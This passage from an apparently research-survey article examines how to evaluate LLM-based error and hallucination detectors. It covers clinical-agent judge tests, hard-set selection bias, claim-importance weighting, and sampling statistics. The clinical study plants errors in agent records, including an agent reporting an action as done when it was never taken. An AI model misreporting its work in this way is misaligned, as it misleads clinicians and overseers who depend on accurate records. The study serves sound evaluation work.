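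### When a mistake would do harm

The evidence so far suggests that detectors struggle with subtle errors, but this doesn't show that they struggle with dangerous ones. Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026) tested whether they do, using AI agents that work in a simulated hospital record system. An agent might look up a patient's potassium level and order a supplement if it is low.

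Ghafouri took 193 correct records of such tasks and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then judged the correct and faulty records separately. The main measure is

Δ = recall − false positive rate,

calculated over pairs of a faulty record and its correct original. It is balanced accuracy on a different scale, since balanced accuracy on those pairs is (1 + Δ)/2. A judge that flags everything scores 0.

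The table gives the average share of faulty records that the judges flagged when they could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the hospital system's responses.

| Planted error | Faulty records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% |
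| Action reported as done but never taken | 60 | 80% |
| Decision contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 78% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 49% |

The first four kinds of error had a Δ between 0.83 and 0.93, and the other four between 0.45 and 0.74. By this measure, wrong patients, doses and units were easier to detect than missing steps, the opposite of what Ghafouri had expected. But the judges flagged 95% of the records with a skipped check, a slightly higher share than for records with a wrong dose. Since Δ for skipped checks was at most 0.74, they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct records.

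Ghafouri also used fixed rules to grade each error by the harm it could cause, and no clinician reviewed the grades. Δ was 0.16 higher for the most dangerous errors than for the rest, so these errors were, if anything, easier to catch here. But there were only 12 of them, and nine were tenfold overdoses or similarly gross dose errors. The test therefore doesn't show whether detectors would catch a dose that is 30% too high, which would be harder to notice and could still hurt someone.

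MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, missed four of the nine most dangerous dose errors, all of them tenfold overdoses. The other five judges caught all nine.

Specific, consequential claims can still be difficult to judge, and misreported values are an example. In the two most harmful grades, most of the judges missed 18 errors, all of them misreported values. Access to the hospital system's responses raised Δ for these errors by 0.64, because the judges needed something to compare the values with. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered it by 0.18. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe", and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

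Claude showed the same weakness with the agents' papers. Even when a plausible number has a source nearby, the judge still has to compare the two correctly and treat a mismatch as an error. By contrast, a tenfold dose may look wrong before the judge consults the record.

For the strongest judge, Ghafouri calculates that 25% of warnings would be right if 1% of records were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

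### Hard sets built from detectors' failures

Researchers often need a hard test set because the ordinary one no longer separates good detectors from very good ones. The obvious way to build one is to keep the items that current detectors get wrong. This makes those detectors look worse than they are and gives any new detector an advantage.

Suppose seven detectors each get 5% of the items wrong, and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them is wrong on 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30% of the items, and those items become the hard set. This set includes all of each detector's mistakes but leaves out most of its correct verdicts. Each detector's error rate on this set is therefore 0.05/0.30 = 17%, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 83%. An eighth detector with the same skill, whose mistakes are independent of the others', would still score 95% on the hard set. A paper that introduced this detector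 could report a gain of 12 points even though it is no better than the other seven.

In practice the advantage would be smaller, because some items are hard for every detector and the new detector would fail on many of them too. The advantage would be larger if the researchers had used only one old detector to choose the items, because that detector would score 0% on a set of its own mistakes.

The ranking of the original seven detectors is more reliable. If the hard set contains every item that any of them got wrong, each detector has as many errors on it as on the full set. All seven are also scored on the same number of items, so their order by accuracy can't change. The gaps between them grow, so two detectors that differ by 2 percentage points on the full set would differ by almost 7 on the hard one.

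A judge study from October 2026 has hard sets of both kinds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven language models pairs of answers and asked which was better. GPT-4o had expanded a correct answer for each question and written a flawed one. The flaw was an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstatement or a missing qualification. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so the researchers made two smaller sets:

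- **Hard-Empirical** has 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong.
- **Hard-Constructed** has 139 items for which Gemini 2.5 Pro made both answers harder to tell apart, without using the judges' mistakes.

On Hard-Empirical, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 80.5%. Haiku did better on missing qualifications, with 70.5% to Sonnet's 59.2%. Neither model's score fairly estimates how often it would fail on hard items in general, because the items were selected partly using the two models' own mistakes. A judge that was not among the seven used for selection would also have an unfair advantage over both.

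The reversal itself does not seem to come from the selection. On Hard-Constructed, the two judges best at detecting missing qualifications were among the bottom three of the seven in overall accuracy. A developer who chose a judge by overall accuracy could therefore pick one that is poor at detecting omissions, such as a missing warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both made the Hard-Constructed items harder and was one of the seven judges, so the set may favour or penalise it. The set is also small. If the four kinds of flaw are about equally common, each has about 35 items, and a score of 60% on one kind would have a margin of error of about 16 points, which is larger than the 11-point gap between Sonnet and Haiku on Hard-Empirical.

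## How can a test give more weight to the claims that matter?

A test can keep every claim and count some for more than others, instead of leaving out the easy ones as a hard test set does. This also avoids choosing claims based on which ones particular detectors got wrong. Counting all errors equally can hide large differences between models. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that models with the same accuracy could differ tenfold in how often they made catastrophic errors.

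### Changing the one fact that answers the question

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether factuality scores change when an answer gets its main point wrong. It uses 6,733 queries from six collections. Of these, 3,000 have a single answer, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography.

GPT-4o answered each query in a paragraph and then made two altered copies, one without the most important piece of information and one with it falsified. For a query about Geronimo's tribe, the falsified copy changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence and leaves the rest unchanged.

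GPT-4o also split every answer into claims and labelled each one vital, okay or less important for answering the query, whether or not it was true. The researchers' metrics, called VITAL, use only the first group:

vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims.

They also report the share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim.

| | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
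|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer: FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single answer: vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Single answer: any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Open-ended: FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended: vital precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Open-ended: any vital claim unsupported | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

When GPT-4o falsified the key fact in a single-answer response, FActScore fell by 6 points and vital precision fell by 24. Most of this difference arises because vital precision counts fewer claims. These responses contain about 22 claims, of which about 4 are vital, so one more wrong vital claim lowers FActScore by about 5 points and vital precision by about 23. Open-ended responses contain about 29 claims, of which about 11 are vital, and their scores fell by similar amounts, 5 points for FActScore and 7 for vital precision.

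The smaller denominator helps only if the labels pick out the right claims. This was easier than usual in the test because GPT-4o chose the most important fact to falsify and later also labelled which claims were vital.

The weakest result is that 45% of unaltered single-answer responses also had a vital claim marked as unsupported. Some of these are probably real errors, since GPT-4o's ordinary answers can be wrong. But if a developer used this measure to find falsified answers in a set where one in ten was falsified, only 18% of the flagged answers would be falsified.

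Precision does not measure whether an answer leaves out a fact, so Wanner and colleagues also compared each answer with a list of facts that GPT-4o had drawn from source documents. Removing the key fact from single-answer responses lowered the share of vital facts covered from 52% to 27%, but the share of responses missing at least one vital fact rose only from 54% to 68%. In the other 32%, GPT-4o still found every vital fact, so the edit had left the information elsewhere in the text, the list was wrong, or the check was wrong.

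### Do checkers do worse on the main claims?

VITAL scores a text, so it doesn't show whether a detector is less accurate on the claims that matter. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,738 unedited claims from answers that eleven older models gave to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Human annotators labelled a claim "main" if it directly answered the question and "supplementary" if it added related information. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a main claim is that the call is free, and a supplementary one is that the hospital may charge for treatment.

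Six models then judged whether a web page supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. The table's first column includes a small group of irrelevant claims that the other columns leave out.

| Model | Accuracy, all claims | Main | Supplementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
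| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |

Every model did worse on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 points, though the gap is statistically significant for only three of the six. Base rates do not explain the gap, because the annotators found 15% of the claims in each group to be contradicted. Sonnet 5 has the highest overall accuracy of the six models but the lowest accuracy on main claims among the top four. Its overall score is high because supplementary claims outnumber main ones by about 2.5 to 1.

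### Other ways to set the weights

VITAL gives vital claims a weight of 1 and all others 0. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, use graded weights and infer them from agreement between models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question. A claim that appears in all three answers gets a weight of 4, one in two answers gets 3, and one in a single answer gets 2. Then

weighted precision = total weight of the true claims / total weight of all claims.

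Weighted recall is the weight of the text's true claims divided by the total weight of the claims in the three reference answers. An optional factor lets a text get full marks with, for example, 80% of that total.

Agreement between models may be a poor measure of a claim's importance. Facts that appear in all three models' outputs are often the best-known ones, so weighting by agreement can give the most weight to easy claims. For example, all three outputs would probably describe Lanny Flaherty as an actor, but they might not list the same films.

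False claims are a bigger problem for matching by content. In the paper's example, a model asked for China's largest ethnic minority names the Han, who are the majority. The reference answers are unlikely to contain that claim, so matching would give the worst error in the answer the lowest weight. Ning and colleagues do not explain how they weight such errors.

They compare their weighted F1 with two people's ratings on 50 questions and report a correlation of 0.70. The p-value of 0.036 is consistent with nine data points, one for each model tested. With so few points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. They give no correlation for an unweighted score, so the result cannot show that the weights helped.

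*Beyond Precision*, which measures how well an answer covers a list of reference facts, has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r) and salience (s). The weight is

importance = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4,

and weighted recall is the total weight of the facts covered divided by the total weight of all the facts. With α = β = 1, a fact rated 5 and 4 has a weight of 1.75, and a fact rated 2 and 2 has a weight of 0.5. An answer that covers only the first has an ordinary recall of 50% and a weighted recall of 78%.

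The two ratings overlap more than the formula suggests. The paper defines salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but the prompt describes it as how important the fact is for answering the query. The paper reports no comparison of the ratings with human judgments.

Both schemes score texts, while *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) puts a severity rule inside a detector, which checks a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints. A language model first lists the statements that the retrieved legal documents don't support, then rates the severity of each from 1 to 5. The detector drops everything below 4. In an answer about consumer courts in Tripura, the first step flagged the location of the state commission, its phone numbers and a closing offer of further help. These were rated 4, 5 and 1, so the detector dropped only the offer.

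HalluDetect's precision was 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model running it, compared with 0.28 and 0.31 for two other detectors. Its recall was lower, at 0.81 to 0.94 against 0.97 and 0.98. The filter may not be the only reason for the higher precision, because HalluDetect also retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot and summarises the earlier conversation. The test labels may also favour HalluDetect, because one section of the paper says that annotators used it to flag hallucinations in the test set, although an appendix describes labelling by legal experts.

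A severity filter also removes any real error rated 3 or lower. Measuring recall with and without the filter would show how many it removes.

Weights can also reflect the harm an error would do. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), a test on battlefield first aid, gives errors about bleeding, airways and breathing a weight of 3, errors about intravenous access or preventing hypothermia 2, and errors about documentation 1. Its score is

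risk-weighted rate = total weight of the errors / number of questions answered.

A model scores 0.10 if 10% of its answers are wrong and all the errors are about documentation, but 0.15 if only 5% are wrong and all the errors are about bleeding. The paper recommends reporting this score with the unweighted error rate and the share of questions answered.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) instead sets weights by hand for phrases in medical advice, such as instructions to change a dose or to avoid seeing a doctor. The resulting score doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, so a correct instruction to go to the emergency room also raises it. A list of such phrases could still help a tester find the claims most worth checking. CORE's weights measure how informative a claim is, not how much it matters.

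### Who decides what matters?

How much a claim matters depends on the reader. A genealogist would care most about Flaherty's birthplace, and a casting director about his film credits. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that the same error is harmless if the user notices it and harmful if the user acts on it, so no label on the text alone can show how harmful it is.

This objection is strongest for open-ended questions. Wanner and colleagues accept that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace. GPT-4o labelled 39% of the claims in open-ended answers as vital, compared with 19% in single-answer ones. When a question has a definite answer, people can agree on which claims give it. Two further annotators relabelled 50 of Niwa and colleagues' claims, and all three sets of importance labels matched for 96% of them.

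But those labels cover only a claim's role in answering the question. A wrong dose in a side remark could do more harm than a wrong main answer, so a test of medical advice needs separate labels for harm.

A second objection is that language models usually assign the labels. Wanner and colleagues print GPT-4o's labels for an answer about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". The claim that the writers wrote it specifically for Whitney Houston is "okay" in the original answer and "vital" in the falsified copy. The release year is "less important" in the original but "okay" once the writers' names are gone. A claim's label therefore seems to depend on the other claims in the list, and the model can rate minor details as more important when an answer omits the main point.

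*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared GPT-4o with assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, on lists of facts that a good answer should contain. GPT-4o labelled 66% to 70% of its facts as vital, and the assessors 59% to 61% of theirs. When each side scored the same systems by coverage of vital facts, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.73 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Within single topics, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54. These figures also reflect differences in the lists and the matching. They still suggest that automatic scoring can compare systems over many questions but is too unreliable to judge one answer.

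Human labels have problems as well. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) call the distinction between vital and okay facts a source of instability. In one of their test sets, 21 of the 75 questions had only one or two vital facts, so changing one label could completely change a system's score on that question. One remedy is to combine the opinions of several assessors. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Dang and Lin (2007) found that scores based on these combined opinions correlate highly with scores designed to represent real users. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz proposes that people decide what information matters and language models do the repetitive matching.

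The third objection is that researchers can choose weights that favour their own method. In Niwa and colleagues' results, a small change in weights can change which model ranks first. Sonnet 5 ranks first when all claims count equally, but loses first place if main claims count more than about 1.5 times as much as other claims. If they counted double, it would rank fourth, behind LLM-jp-4, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Swallow. The top four are so close that neither order means much, but readers could not tell this from a paper that printed only one of them.

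Weights affect the rankings of other benchmarks to different degrees. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) recomputed its ranking under several scoring rules. The same four models stayed at the top, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tried three alternatives to its weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and no model moved by more than one place.

Researchers sometimes have to decide whether to weight claims at all. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) rejected a score based on vital facts alone as too strict for its data, and counted every fact. That may well be reasonable, but readers can judge such a choice better if they know whether the researchers made it before seeing the results.

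### A procedure for reporting results

Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by reporting each group of claims separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. A useful report on a detector would include five things:

1. The base rate and the claim mix, with an account of who labelled the groups and how the test counts uncheckable claims.
2. Recall and the false positive rate for each group, with the number of claims behind each figure.
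3. Detector precision at the base rate and claim mix that users will encounter.
4. The results of checking a random sample of the claims that the detector did not flag.
5. The scores of trivial rules, such as flagging nothing, everything or every risky claim.

If the researchers also want a weighted score, they should fix the weights in advance and print the unweighted score beside it.

The third item needs the rates for each group. Let s be a group's share of the claims, π its base rate, r the detector's recall on it and f the false positive rate. Then

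detector precision = Σ s π r / Σ s [π r + (1 − π) f],

where both sums run over the groups. The imaginary detector in the 1,000-claim example had a recall of 90% on easy claims and 60% on risky ones, with false positive rates of 2% and 25%. Suppose a developer uses it on newer text in which 95% of the claims are easy, and that 0.5% of the easy claims and 20% of the risky ones are false.

| Per 1,000 claims | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
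|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | 39 | 10.3 | 26% | 70% |
| Flag every risky claim | 50 | 10 | 20% | 68% |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 14.8 | 1.5% | 100% |

The detector's overall rates in the original test, a recall of 63.5% and a false positive rate of 5.5%, would give a precision of only 15% at the new base rate. That estimate is wrong because the mix of claims has changed along with the base rate. The table also shows that the detector adds little here. It catches about as many errors as a rule that flags every risky claim without checking it, and saves people 11 checks in every 1,000 claims.

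The audit of unflagged claims must be large to show that the detector misses few errors. If people check 300 unflagged claims and find no errors, the 95% interval for the error rate still runs from 0 to 1.3%, so 10,000 unflagged claims could contain about 130 errors. If the detector had caught 60 real errors, its recall could be as low as 32%.

### How many errors does a test need?

Even a large test set may contain few errors. If 1% of 1,000 claims are false, the set contains 10 errors. A detector that catches 6 has a measured recall of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. Two detectors could differ by 30 points in true recall and still plausibly get the same result on this test.

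Those limits come from the Wilson method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends for small samples, along with Bayesian intervals. Other common methods can give intervals that are much too narrow. In simulations with 15 yes-or-no items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that 95% intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data, contained the true value only 69.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Wilson intervals. If a detector caught all 10 errors, the bootstrap interval for its recall would have no width and sit at 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%.

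Measuring a recall of 60% to within 10 points requires about 92 errors. If 1% of claims are wrong, finding that many means checking about 9,200 randomly chosen claims. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators to check each one against web sources. At that price, checking 9,200 claims would cost about $69,000.

A cheaper approach is to check more of the claims that are likely to be wrong, then adjust the results for the uneven sampling. Suppose 90% of the claims in a text are easy and 10% are risky, and that 0.1% of the easy claims and 9% of the risky ones are false, so the base rate of false claims is about 1%. The tester can pay for 1,000 checks and uses 500 on each group.

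| | Easy | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text | 90% | 10% |
| Claims checked | 500 | 500 |
| Expected errors | 0.5 | 45 |
| Weight of each checked claim | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 |

The sample now contains about 45 errors instead of 10. If the detector catches 27 of the 45 risky ones, its recall on risky claims is again 60%, but the interval narrows to 45–73%.

The weights restore the proportions of the original text. Each one is the group's share of the text divided by its share of the sample, and the tester adds up weights instead of counting claims:

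estimated recall = total weight of the false claims flagged / total weight of all the false claims.

The same weighting applies to the false positive rate and detector precision. If the false positive rate is 2% on easy claims and 25% on risky ones, the overall rate is 13% in the raw sample and 4% after weighting. Weighting also lowers detector precision from 18% to 12%.

Errors among the easy claims are rare, but each one counts as much as nine errors among the risky claims. If the sample included one and the detector missed it, estimated recall would drop from 60% to 50%. Recall on risky claims alone would not change, which is another reason to report the groups separately.

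In a simulated test with very uneven classes, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared random sampling with taking 60 items from each of ten groups and reweighting. Both methods' estimates of recall averaged 0.95, the true value, but their standard deviation was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with the groups.

The same method can reduce the work of auditing unflagged claims. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes it for harmful comments that a website has left up. A classifier sorts the comments into bins, people label a random sample from each bin, and each bin's results count in proportion to its size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people supply the labels. For hallucinations, the detector's own suspicion scores could define the bins.

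Grouping alone may gain little unless the labels are concentrated where the errors are. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), stratified sampling did no better than random sampling with 100 labels, while importance sampling, which chooses items with a probability that rises with their score, was 8 to 12 times as efficient. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) also describes importance sampling as generally more effective than stratified sampling.

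Researchers sometimes oversample errors without reweighting the results to the original proportions. BingCheck, a set of checked claims, originally had 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones. Ning and colleagues kept all 42 false claims but only 100 true ones to balance the classes. On this set, their detector, running on GPT-4o-mini, had a recall of 0.76, a false positive rate of 0.14 and a precision of 0.70. Each true claim they kept represents about 36 in the original, so the 14 false alarms represent about 500. At the original proportions, precision would be about 0.06.
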